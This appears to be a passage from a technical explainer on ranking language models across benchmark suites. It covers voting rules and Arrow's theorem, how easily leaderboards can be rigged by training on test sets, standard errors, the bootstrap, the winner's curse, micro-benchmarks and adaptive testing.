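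- *Unanimity.* If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B, so adding or removing another model can't change it.

Mean win rate and the Borda count meet the first two conditions but not the third. Pairwise majority meets all three, but it can produce cycles, so it doesn't always give a ranking. A cleverer way to combine the ranks can't solve the problem completely.

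Some rules are better than others, and not every leaderboard has this fault. The theorem requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but the rankings from real tasks are usually too similar for the worst cases to arise. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* found a *Condorcet winner*, a model that beats each of the others on a majority of tasks, in each of two large suites, though cycles could still exist among the models below the winner.

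The theorem also doesn't cover averages of raw scores, which use more information than rankings. Adding a model to the LaMini table doesn't change the other models' averages, so their order stays the same. With z-scores or min-max scaling, the order can again depend on which models are included. Raw averages avoid this dependence only by assuming that a point is worth the same on every task, which is the assumption that led people to try voting rules. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with a much larger scale than the others can come close to being a dictator, meaning that it alone determines the ranking.

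Researchers have tried several other voting rules on language benchmarks. According to Zhang and Hardt, Colombo and colleagues (2022) proposed one based on the *Kemeny consensus*, the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one task ordering one pair of models the other way. In the cyclic example, the order X, Y, Z has ten disagreements and every other order has more. That order goes against only the narrowest majority, Z's five-to-four win over X. *Vote'n'Rank*, by Rofin and colleagues, offers eight procedures based on each task's ranking. Himmi and colleagues adapted the Borda count for models that lack scores on some tasks. Arrow's theorem applies to all of these rules, though they fail in different cases.

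### More varied suites are less stable

Arrow's theorem shows that a problem can occur, but not how large it is on real benchmarks, so Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of existing suites.

The first is *diversity*, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. They add up each model's ranks over the k tasks and compare the totals. If all the tasks agree, the best model's total is k and the worst model's is k times the number of models. If the tasks disagree at random, all the totals are about the same. With n models,

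diversity = 1 − 12S / (k² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. The result is 0 when every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 when the rankings are unrelated.

The second is *sensitivity*, or how far the overall ranking can move after a change that should be irrelevant. Which change this is depends on the kind of rule.

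For suites that use mean win rate, Zhang and Hardt rank the top 20% of models among themselves, then search the remaining 80% for the group that most changes this ranking when added.

Adding models to a suite that averages scores doesn't change how the existing models rank, so the paper adds noise to the tasks instead. If an evaluator replaces half of a task's answer key with random labels, every difference between models on that task shrinks by about half, but their order on it should stay the same. Adding noise therefore has the same effect as giving the task less weight. The paper searches for the amount of noise in each task that changes the overall ranking most, and this search can randomise 99% or more of a task's labels.

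Zhang and Hardt report the effect of each disturbance in two ways: the share of model pairs that change order, and the largest change in any model's rank as a share of the largest change possible. They tested seven suites that use averages, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and the image suite VTAB, and eleven that use mean win rate. Three of the eleven come from HELM, seven from its counterpart for image generators, and one from a programming leaderboard. The table gives the figures for three of the suites that use averages.

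| Suite | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs that change order | Largest move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the suites that use averages, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that change order and 0.77 with the largest move. Across those that use mean win rate, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of the win-rate suites, the search could move a top model by at least half the length of the ranking by changing only which weaker models were included.

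Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions, since no reweighting can change the order of models if all the tasks agree, but some reweighting usually can if they disagree. Zhang and Hardt compared existing suites with two artificial extremes, one with a single task copied 100 times and one with 100 tasks of random scores. The existing suites offered a compromise roughly as good as a straight line between the two, and no better. Adding varied tasks to a suite therefore broadens its coverage but also makes the overall ranking depend more on the weights.

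Sensitivity measures a worst case, since few evaluators would give one task a hundred times the weight of another. But even when the search had to leave at least half of each task's labels intact, 13% of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change order, and one model could move about 45 places out of 100. The data cover only the top 100 of several thousand models. These 100 are probably similar overall, so the tasks are less likely to rank them in the same order.

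The LaMini table is another example of high diversity and low stability. Diversity works out to 0.91 for its three models, although a high value is easy to get with so few. Cutting the ten tasks on which LLaMA trails both tuned models to less than about 19% of their original weight completely reverses the ranking by average score. Mean win rates stay the same under such noise, because the order of the models on each task doesn't change. Neither kind of rule is more stable in general, since rankings by average score can change with the weights of the tasks, and rankings by mean win rate can change with the list of models.

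### How many tasks a developer must train on

Voting rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. Training a model on one of the suite's datasets is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate higher. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026) calculates the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place under each rule.

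The paper used published scores from HELM for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and from the Open LLM Leaderboard for 4,507 models on 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It treated every model in turn as the one the developer wants to promote. The table shows the median number of subjects or tasks the developer would need.

| Rule | MMLU subjects | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
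| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100%, has no effect on its other scores, and leaves the other models as they are. In reality, training on leaked test data may raise a score to less than 100% and may hurt performance on other tasks. The paper describes its assumptions as deliberately favourable to the developer.

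They also widen the gap between the mean and the mean win rate. Suppose the best rival scores 70% on every task and the developer's model scores 40%. Under the mean, a perfect score on one task makes up for the 30-point deficit on another, so the model can draw level with perfect scores on half the tasks. Under mean win rate, 100% earns no more than 71%. And when thousands of models take part, the rival loses almost nothing by dropping from first to second on a task, so the developer's model has to come first or nearly first on almost every task to catch up.

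The paper also adjusts the results for how much room each model has to improve, dividing the number of tasks needed by roughly the number that would be needed if every task offered the same gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the median ratio is 0.81 when models are ranked by mean score and 0.92 when they are ranked by mean win rate, a much smaller difference than without the adjustment. On MMLU, the ratios are 0.57 and 0.90. Much of the mean score's weakness therefore comes from a few tasks where a model can gain a lot.

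The median model is usually weak, and its developer is unlikely to be trying for first place, so models near the top matter more. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the one already in first place, could rank first by mean score after training on at most five subjects. By mean win rate, only the model already in first place could. After training on at most ten BIG-Bench Hard tasks, 19.3% of models could rank first by mean score and 3.4% by mean win rate. The MMLU figures are imprecise because the models come from few developers.

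In the LaMini table, which has only three models, the difference is small. LLaMA would need perfect scores on the two MultiNLI datasets to rank first by task mean, and on three datasets to rank first by mean win rate.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also proves that finding the optimal set of datasets for rigging a ranking by mean win rate is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection in practice, because standard optimisation software found the exact answer for every model in both suites.

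These results are a good argument for mean win rate when the main worry is that a developer will train on a few of the tests. But the calculation keeps the list of models fixed, so it doesn't account for the fact that a developer could also reach first place by adding models to the leaderboard that shift the win rates in its favor.

### HELM's change of rule

HELM is the best-known benchmark that uses mean win rate. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) introduced a smaller version with ten test scenarios, including medical exam questions, legal questions and translation. The scenarios use different metrics, such as exact match, F1, and BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation. Liang and colleagues considered a plain average easy to understand but "dubious semantically", because it adds up different kinds of quantity. They chose mean win rate because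 it still makes sense when the metrics have different scales, but acknowledged that nobody can interpret a win rate by itself, since it depends on the full set of models.

HELM's later leaderboards went back to averages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* reports that HELM Capabilities, from March 2025, ranked models by mean score because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a lot with small differences in scores. Stanford CRFM also reported mean scores for HELM Long Context in September 2025 and HELM Arabic in December 2025.

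The published results of HELM Long Context show what the choice changes. The leaderboard tests 11 models on five tasks with very long texts and 100 questions each. The win rates below come from those scores and count a tie as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Place by mean | Mean win rate | Place by win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 65% | 5 |
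| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 72% | 2 |

GPT-4.1 is clearly first under either ranking method, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Maverick scores higher than GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks. On one of them, summarising novels, it leads by 0.161 to 0.160, and differences this small can change a win rate.

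Summarisation hardly affects the ranking by mean score, because all its scores lie between 0.110 and 0.176, while those on one of the question-answering tasks run from 0.56 to 0.88. Mean win rate gives summarisation as much influence as the other tasks.

### The same models ranked both ways

Sassella and colleagues ranked EngGPT2-16B-A3B and fifteen other models both by average rank and by average score. For the first ranking, they ranked the models on each metric and averaged the ranks within each of eight benchmarks, then across the benchmarks. For the second, they averaged the scores in the same way. Each benchmark therefore has equal weight in both rankings, however many metrics it has.

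The two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of adjacent models, so Kendall's tau is 0.98. EngGPT2 is seventh in both. Its mean rank is 8.0, which corresponds to a mean win rate of 53%.

Close agreement between the two rankings is to be expected when models differ this much. Their average scores run from 21% to 86%, and a model that is far better overall will usually have both more wins and a higher average. Sassella and colleagues warn that the order depends heavily on which datasets they included. The choice between ranks and scores seems to matter much less here.

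Only Google's Gemma 3 12B and Mistral's Ministral 3 8B change places. Gemma has the higher average score, 72.7% against 71.2%, but Ministral has the slightly better mean rank, 5.0 against 5.1. Ministral scores higher on six of the eight benchmarks, including science questions, Italian and long documents, mostly by a few points. Gemma scores higher on school mathematics and on HumanEval, a programming test, where the gap of 82.0% to 52.8% is enough by itself to put Gemma ahead on average. Pairwise majority would put Ministral first, which is reasonable for someone who wants a model for many different jobs but a poor guide for someone who mainly wants help with code.

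## Sampling error in an average over tasks

Alpaca would have ranked above LaMini-LLaMA by mean win rate if it had answered eleven more questions correctly on RTE and SciQ. Either model could easily have gained or lost that many correct answers if the tests had contained different questions of the same kind. The *standard error* of a score measures how much it typically varies with the choice of questions.

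### From one task to the average

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). The mean of n independent results has 1/n of that variance, so

standard error of a task score = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The exact value of p is unknown, so the formula uses the observed score instead. LaMini-LLaMA's 67.1% on the 277 questions of RTE has a standard error of √(0.671 × 0.329 / 277) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Biderman and colleagues report margins that match this calculation, such as 38.0 ± 2.78 for GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Challenge.

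Different tasks use different questions, so their errors are roughly independent and their variances add up. If eⱼ is the standard error on task j, then

standard error of the task mean = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₖ²) / k

For LaMini-LLaMA this gives 0.41 points. The table shows where it comes from, using the scores and test sizes that Wu and colleagues report.

| Task | Questions | Score | Standard error | Share of the average's error variance |
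| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTE | 277 | 67.1 | 2.8 | 21% |
| WSC273 | 273 | 76.2 | 2.6 | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 42.8 | 2.2 | 13% |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 70.5 | 1.4 | 5% |
| SST | 872 | 93.6 | 0.8 | 2% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 63.9 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The five smallest tasks contain 4% of the questions but produce 72% of the error variance. Doubling the size of HellaSwag would therefore barely improve the precision of the average, but enlarging RTE would help. The example-weighted mean has about half the error (0.21 points) because it gives the small tasks little weight.

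These figures are approximate. ReCoRD uses F1, so the formula gives an upper limit. Several RACE questions can share a passage, so their results aren't fully independent and the true error is probably a little larger.

LLaMA's average has a standard error of 0.43. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.6. LaMini-LLaMA's lead of 7.4 points is then about twelve standard errors, which is far too large to be explained by chance in the selection of questions.

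### If the tasks had been different

That calculation keeps the fifteen tasks fixed. Another approach is to treat them as a random sample from a large population of possible tasks, and to ask how much the lead would vary with a different sample. The raw material is then the fifteen differences between the models' scores. If s is their standard deviation,

standard error of the mean difference = s / √k

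Here s is 15.0, so the standard error is 3.9 points. With so few tasks, a 95% interval must extend 2.14 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. The same calculation for the other two pairs gives similar results.

| Comparison | Lead | 95% interval, other questions | 95% interval, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMini-LLaMA over LLaMA | 7.45 | 6.3 to 8.6 | −0.8 to 15.7 |
| LaMini-LLaMA over Alpaca | 3.41 | 2.3 to 4.6 | −1.7 to 8.5 |
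| Alpaca over LLaMA | 4.05 | 2.9 to 5.2 | −1.1 to 9.2 |

Every lead is clear by the first kind of interval, and none is by the second. To see why, let σ² be the variance of the true differences across the population of tasks, and let eⱼ now be the standard error of the difference on task j. Then

variance of the mean difference = σ²/k + (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₖ²)/k²

The first interval includes only the second term. Adding questions shrinks that term but does not change σ²/k. Question sampling accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the fifteen differences, so with unlimited questions per task the standard error would fall from 3.86 to 3.81. Reducing it to 1 point would take more than 200 tasks.

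The first interval applies to new questions from the same fifteen datasets, on which LaMini-LLaMA would almost certainly lead again. The second is more relevant when the average is meant to represent language ability in general. The difference on a single new task is more uncertain still, with a 95% range from about −26 to 41 points if the differences across tasks follow a normal distribution.

However, the second interval assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, and they were not. Merging the two MultiNLI sets into one task, for instance, lowers the lead to 5.9 points and gives an interval from −2.3 to 14.2.

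The mixture of task types matters more. On the six classification tasks alone, the interval for LaMini-LLaMA's mean gain over LLaMA runs from 8.5 to 35.3 points. On the other nine, it runs from −6.3 to 1.9. If classification always made up 40% of the suite, as it does here, the standard error of the overall lead would be 2.3 instead of 3.9, and the interval would run from about 2 to 13. So a good part of the uncertainty is about which mixture of tasks the average should represent, and no statistical formula can settle that. (The split follows a pattern already visible in the scores, which makes these narrower intervals somewhat optimistic.)

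The interval over tasks is best read as a rough measure of how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. The studies that re-ranked models on every subset of SuperGLUE tasks measured this dependence more directly, but they too were limited to tasks already chosen for the benchmark.

### Pairing and resampling

Two models that take the same test usually find many of the same questions hard. A *paired* comparison uses this by looking only at the questions on which they differ. If model A alone is right on b questions out of n and model B alone is right on c, then

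difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A scores 72% and model B scores 70% on the same 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the 2-point difference is 2.0 points. If only A is right on 40 questions and only B is right on 20, the paired standard error is 0.8 points, which makes the lead much harder to attribute to chance.

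Wu and colleagues report totals rather than answers to individual questions, so the 0.6 points above were calculated assuming independence and are probably a little too high. The interval over tasks is already paired because it is calculated from the difference on each task. Without pairing, its standard error would be 5.9 points instead of 3.9.

The *bootstrap* estimates the standard error by resampling instead of using a formula. The software draws n questions from the test with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated scores is the estimate. This is useful for metrics such as F1, whose standard error has no simple formula, and evaluation harnesses such as lm-eval can calculate errors this way. For plain accuracy, the bootstrap gives practically the same answer as the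 formula.

A bootstrap error depends on whether the software resamples questions or whole tasks. Resampling questions within each task reproduces the small error of about 0.4 points on LaMini-LLaMA's average. Resampling whole tasks gives an error of 3.7 points on its lead over LLaMA, slightly below the 3.9 from the formula because the simple bootstrap doesn't correct for the small number of tasks. An error reported with an average is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says what was resampled. Neither error includes variation from prompt wording.

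### Repeated runs

Running a model again adds little information when the software scores log-likelihoods, because the same model and prompt give almost the same probabilities each time. Repeated runs matter more when models write their answers with some randomness, and most for agents, which may take a hundred steps to complete a job.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation for seven recent models. The benchmark has 100 programming jobs written by experienced engineers and gives partial credit for incomplete solutions. Each model attempted each job five times. The margins in the table are for 95% intervals.

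| Model | Score | Margin over jobs | Margin over runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |

For the seven models, the margins of error from the choice of tasks are two to ten times as wide as those from variation between runs. The highest ratio, for Claude Fable 5.1, is probably a fluke. Its scores on individual tasks varied more between runs than any other model's, enough to imply a between-run margin of about ±1.5, and a margin estimated from only five runs can easily come out too low. The other six models have ratios between two and four, so a leaderboard that reports only the variation between runs leaves out most of the uncertainty.

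Vrdoljak and colleagues call the jobs "tasks", but each one is equivalent to a single question in the LaMini suite. Their wider margins account for question sampling, not for how the models would do on a different benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is third on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, within a point of the leader. On ExpertCrowd-SWE it is sixth, almost 35 points behind. The two benchmarks score solutions differently, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, but a reader could not have predicted such a drop in rank from either benchmark's margins.

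Pairing also makes the comparison more precise here. The separate intervals for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overlap, but the paired interval for Fable's lead runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points and excludes zero. The paired interval for Opus's lead over Astra runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points and includes zero, so Vrdoljak and colleagues treat the two leaders as tied.

Whether a difference between two models is clear also depends on whether one counts wins or averages scores. Qwen 3.8 Max beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and loses on 32, a split that would happen less than 1% of the time if each model were equally likely to win a task. But DeepSeek's wins are larger, which reduces Qwen's average lead to 1.0 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.5 that includes zero.

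### The winner's curse

A standard error applies to the score of a model chosen in advance. The model at the top of a leaderboard is selected by its score, and a high score is more likely when the model was lucky with the questions. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if nobody cheated. Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*.

If ten equally good models take a test and their errors are independent, the best score exceeds their true ability by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With a hundred models, the excess is about 2.5 standard errors. The effect is smaller for real models because they differ in ability and tend to fail on the same questions.

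Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size with a modified bootstrap:

1. Draw m of the benchmark's N questions with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Rank the models on this sample and note how far the winner's score on it exceeds that model's score on the full benchmark.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample exaggerates the effect.

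In the usual bootstrap, each resample is as large as the original sample (m = N), so small observed gaps between models would count as real even though they may be due to chance. Smaller resamples are noisier, and the noise hides those gaps.

In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 problems, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. The estimated inflation in the top score was 0.9 points, which lowers both to 78.3%. In the resampled rankings, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry did so 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the leading group, and a stricter setting raises that to 29. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

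Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and on 12 of them the leading group contained more than one entry. The largest correction was on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 questions. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many questions.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark and rescored the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known abilities, it removed most of the average bias, but the typical error on a single leaderboard fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. It can also overcorrect when the models' true abilities differ by about as much as the noise.

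The same problem arises when researchers use averages to choose training data. In the LaMini experiments, the three best datasets for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 gave averages within 0.3 points of one another. Each average probably has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the sampling of questions alone, so these results can't reliably rank the three datasets. The highest average is also likely to be a little too high.

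### How large a gap a small test can detect

Researchers have proposed several methods for replacing a long benchmark with a very short one. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) asked how far apart two models' scores must be on the full benchmark for a short version to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They tested this with the stored answers of several hundred models.

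With normally distributed errors, this smallest detectable gap is about 0.84 standard errors of the difference. For LLaMA and LaMini-LLaMA, assuming independent errors, it is about 3.5 points on RTE and 0.5 points on HellaSwag. RTE is therefore not much better than a micro-benchmark, although it has the same weight in the average as HellaSwag.

With ten randomly chosen MMLU questions, the smallest detectable gap was 20 points. Careful selection made it much smaller. The best method, Anchor Points, groups questions that earlier models tended to answer alike and takes one from each group. But with ten questions, no method could reliably detect gaps below 3 points on MMLU or 3.5 on MMLU-Pro. (The paper gives the limit for BIG-Bench Hard as both 4 and 6 points.) With about 250 questions or more, random selection did roughly as well as the more elaborate methods, and the detectable gap was around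 2 points.

A short test is most useful for telling very different models apart. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models of 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, 51% of the pairs of models were too close to rank reliably, and 21% still were with 1,000 questions.

Rankings from a subset of questions can correlate highly with the full benchmark's rankings and still vary with which questions are drawn. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, kept about 35% of the questions from 15 benchmarks, and the resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the full ones. But when they redrew the questions repeatedly, the average tau between the rankings from two draws was 0.69.

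### Choosing and weighting questions by difficulty

Plain accuracy treats every question alike, although an easy question reveals little about a strong model and a very hard one reveals little about a weak model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow a remedy from school and university testing. They model the probability that a language model with ability θ answers question j correctly as

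pⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)))

Here bⱼ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The *discrimination* aⱼ measures how sharply that chance rises with ability around that point. Hofmann and colleagues estimated both numbers for every question from the results of 102 models on the old Open LLM Leaderboard.

A new model then takes an adaptive test. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused question with the most *information*, which is

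Iⱼ = aⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

A question carries the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. At a discrimination of 1, a question that matches the model's ability carries about 5.5 times as much information as one that is 3 units too easy. Doubling the discrimination of a matched question quadruples its information. The final score is the estimated ability, not the percentage right.

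The researchers tested the method on versions of six base models saved at different stages of training, using six benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. In the table, *rank distance* is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to test the same ability. *Fluctuation* is the score's total movement from one saved version to the next, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

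| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance with 10 questions and nearly all of it with 500. The steadier scores in longer tests come from adaptive selection. It also tends to skip faulty questions, because these are usually poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and an adaptive sample contained 0.01.

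The method needs up-to-date results from other models. If none of the 102 models answered a question correctly, the method can't estimate its difficulty, so there would soon be no useful questions left for a much stronger new model. Hofmann and colleagues left instruction-tuned models out of the experiment. Tuning can change which questions are hard, especially when a base model gives the same label every time, so difficulties estimated from base models may not apply to their tuned versions.

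Adaptive testing reduces the error within each benchmark but does not determine which benchmarks to include. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single ability scale for all six benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

### Questions with several good answers

Some of the noise comes from the answer key. If a question has two equally good answers and the key lists one, a model that always gives a good answer may match the key only half the time. On 100 such questions it would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5 points. Two such models could easily score 7 points apart. In a mean over fifteen tasks, that gap would shift the difference between their averages by about half a point.

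Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this in general terms. He defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reference answer before one has seen the question, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the question removes. R* is 1 if the question fully determines the answer and lower if several answers remain legitimate. Majumdar distinguishes missing information that someone could supply, such as an unstated programming requirement, from matters of taste that no extra information would settle.

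He then considers a benchmark with R* below 1 that scores by exact match, with each reference drawn at random from the legitimate answers. He proves that the models' scores from two independent evaluations can't correlate perfectly. He therefore argues that leaderboard totals mislead when they combine such tasks with tasks that have one right answer, because strong results on the single-answer tasks can hide noisy rankings on the others.

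The proof doesn't establish how large the effect is. His two evaluations also draw their questions at random, so scores would usually vary somewhat even on tasks with a single right answer. Most of the LaMini tasks offer a fixed set of options, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. For example, more than one ending to a HellaSwag passage can seem reasonable, and people can disagree about whether a mixed film review is favourable.

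A published benchmark's answer key also stays the same across evaluations. A model whose habits happen to match the choices made in the key gains the same advantage every time, so rerunning the test won't reveal it.
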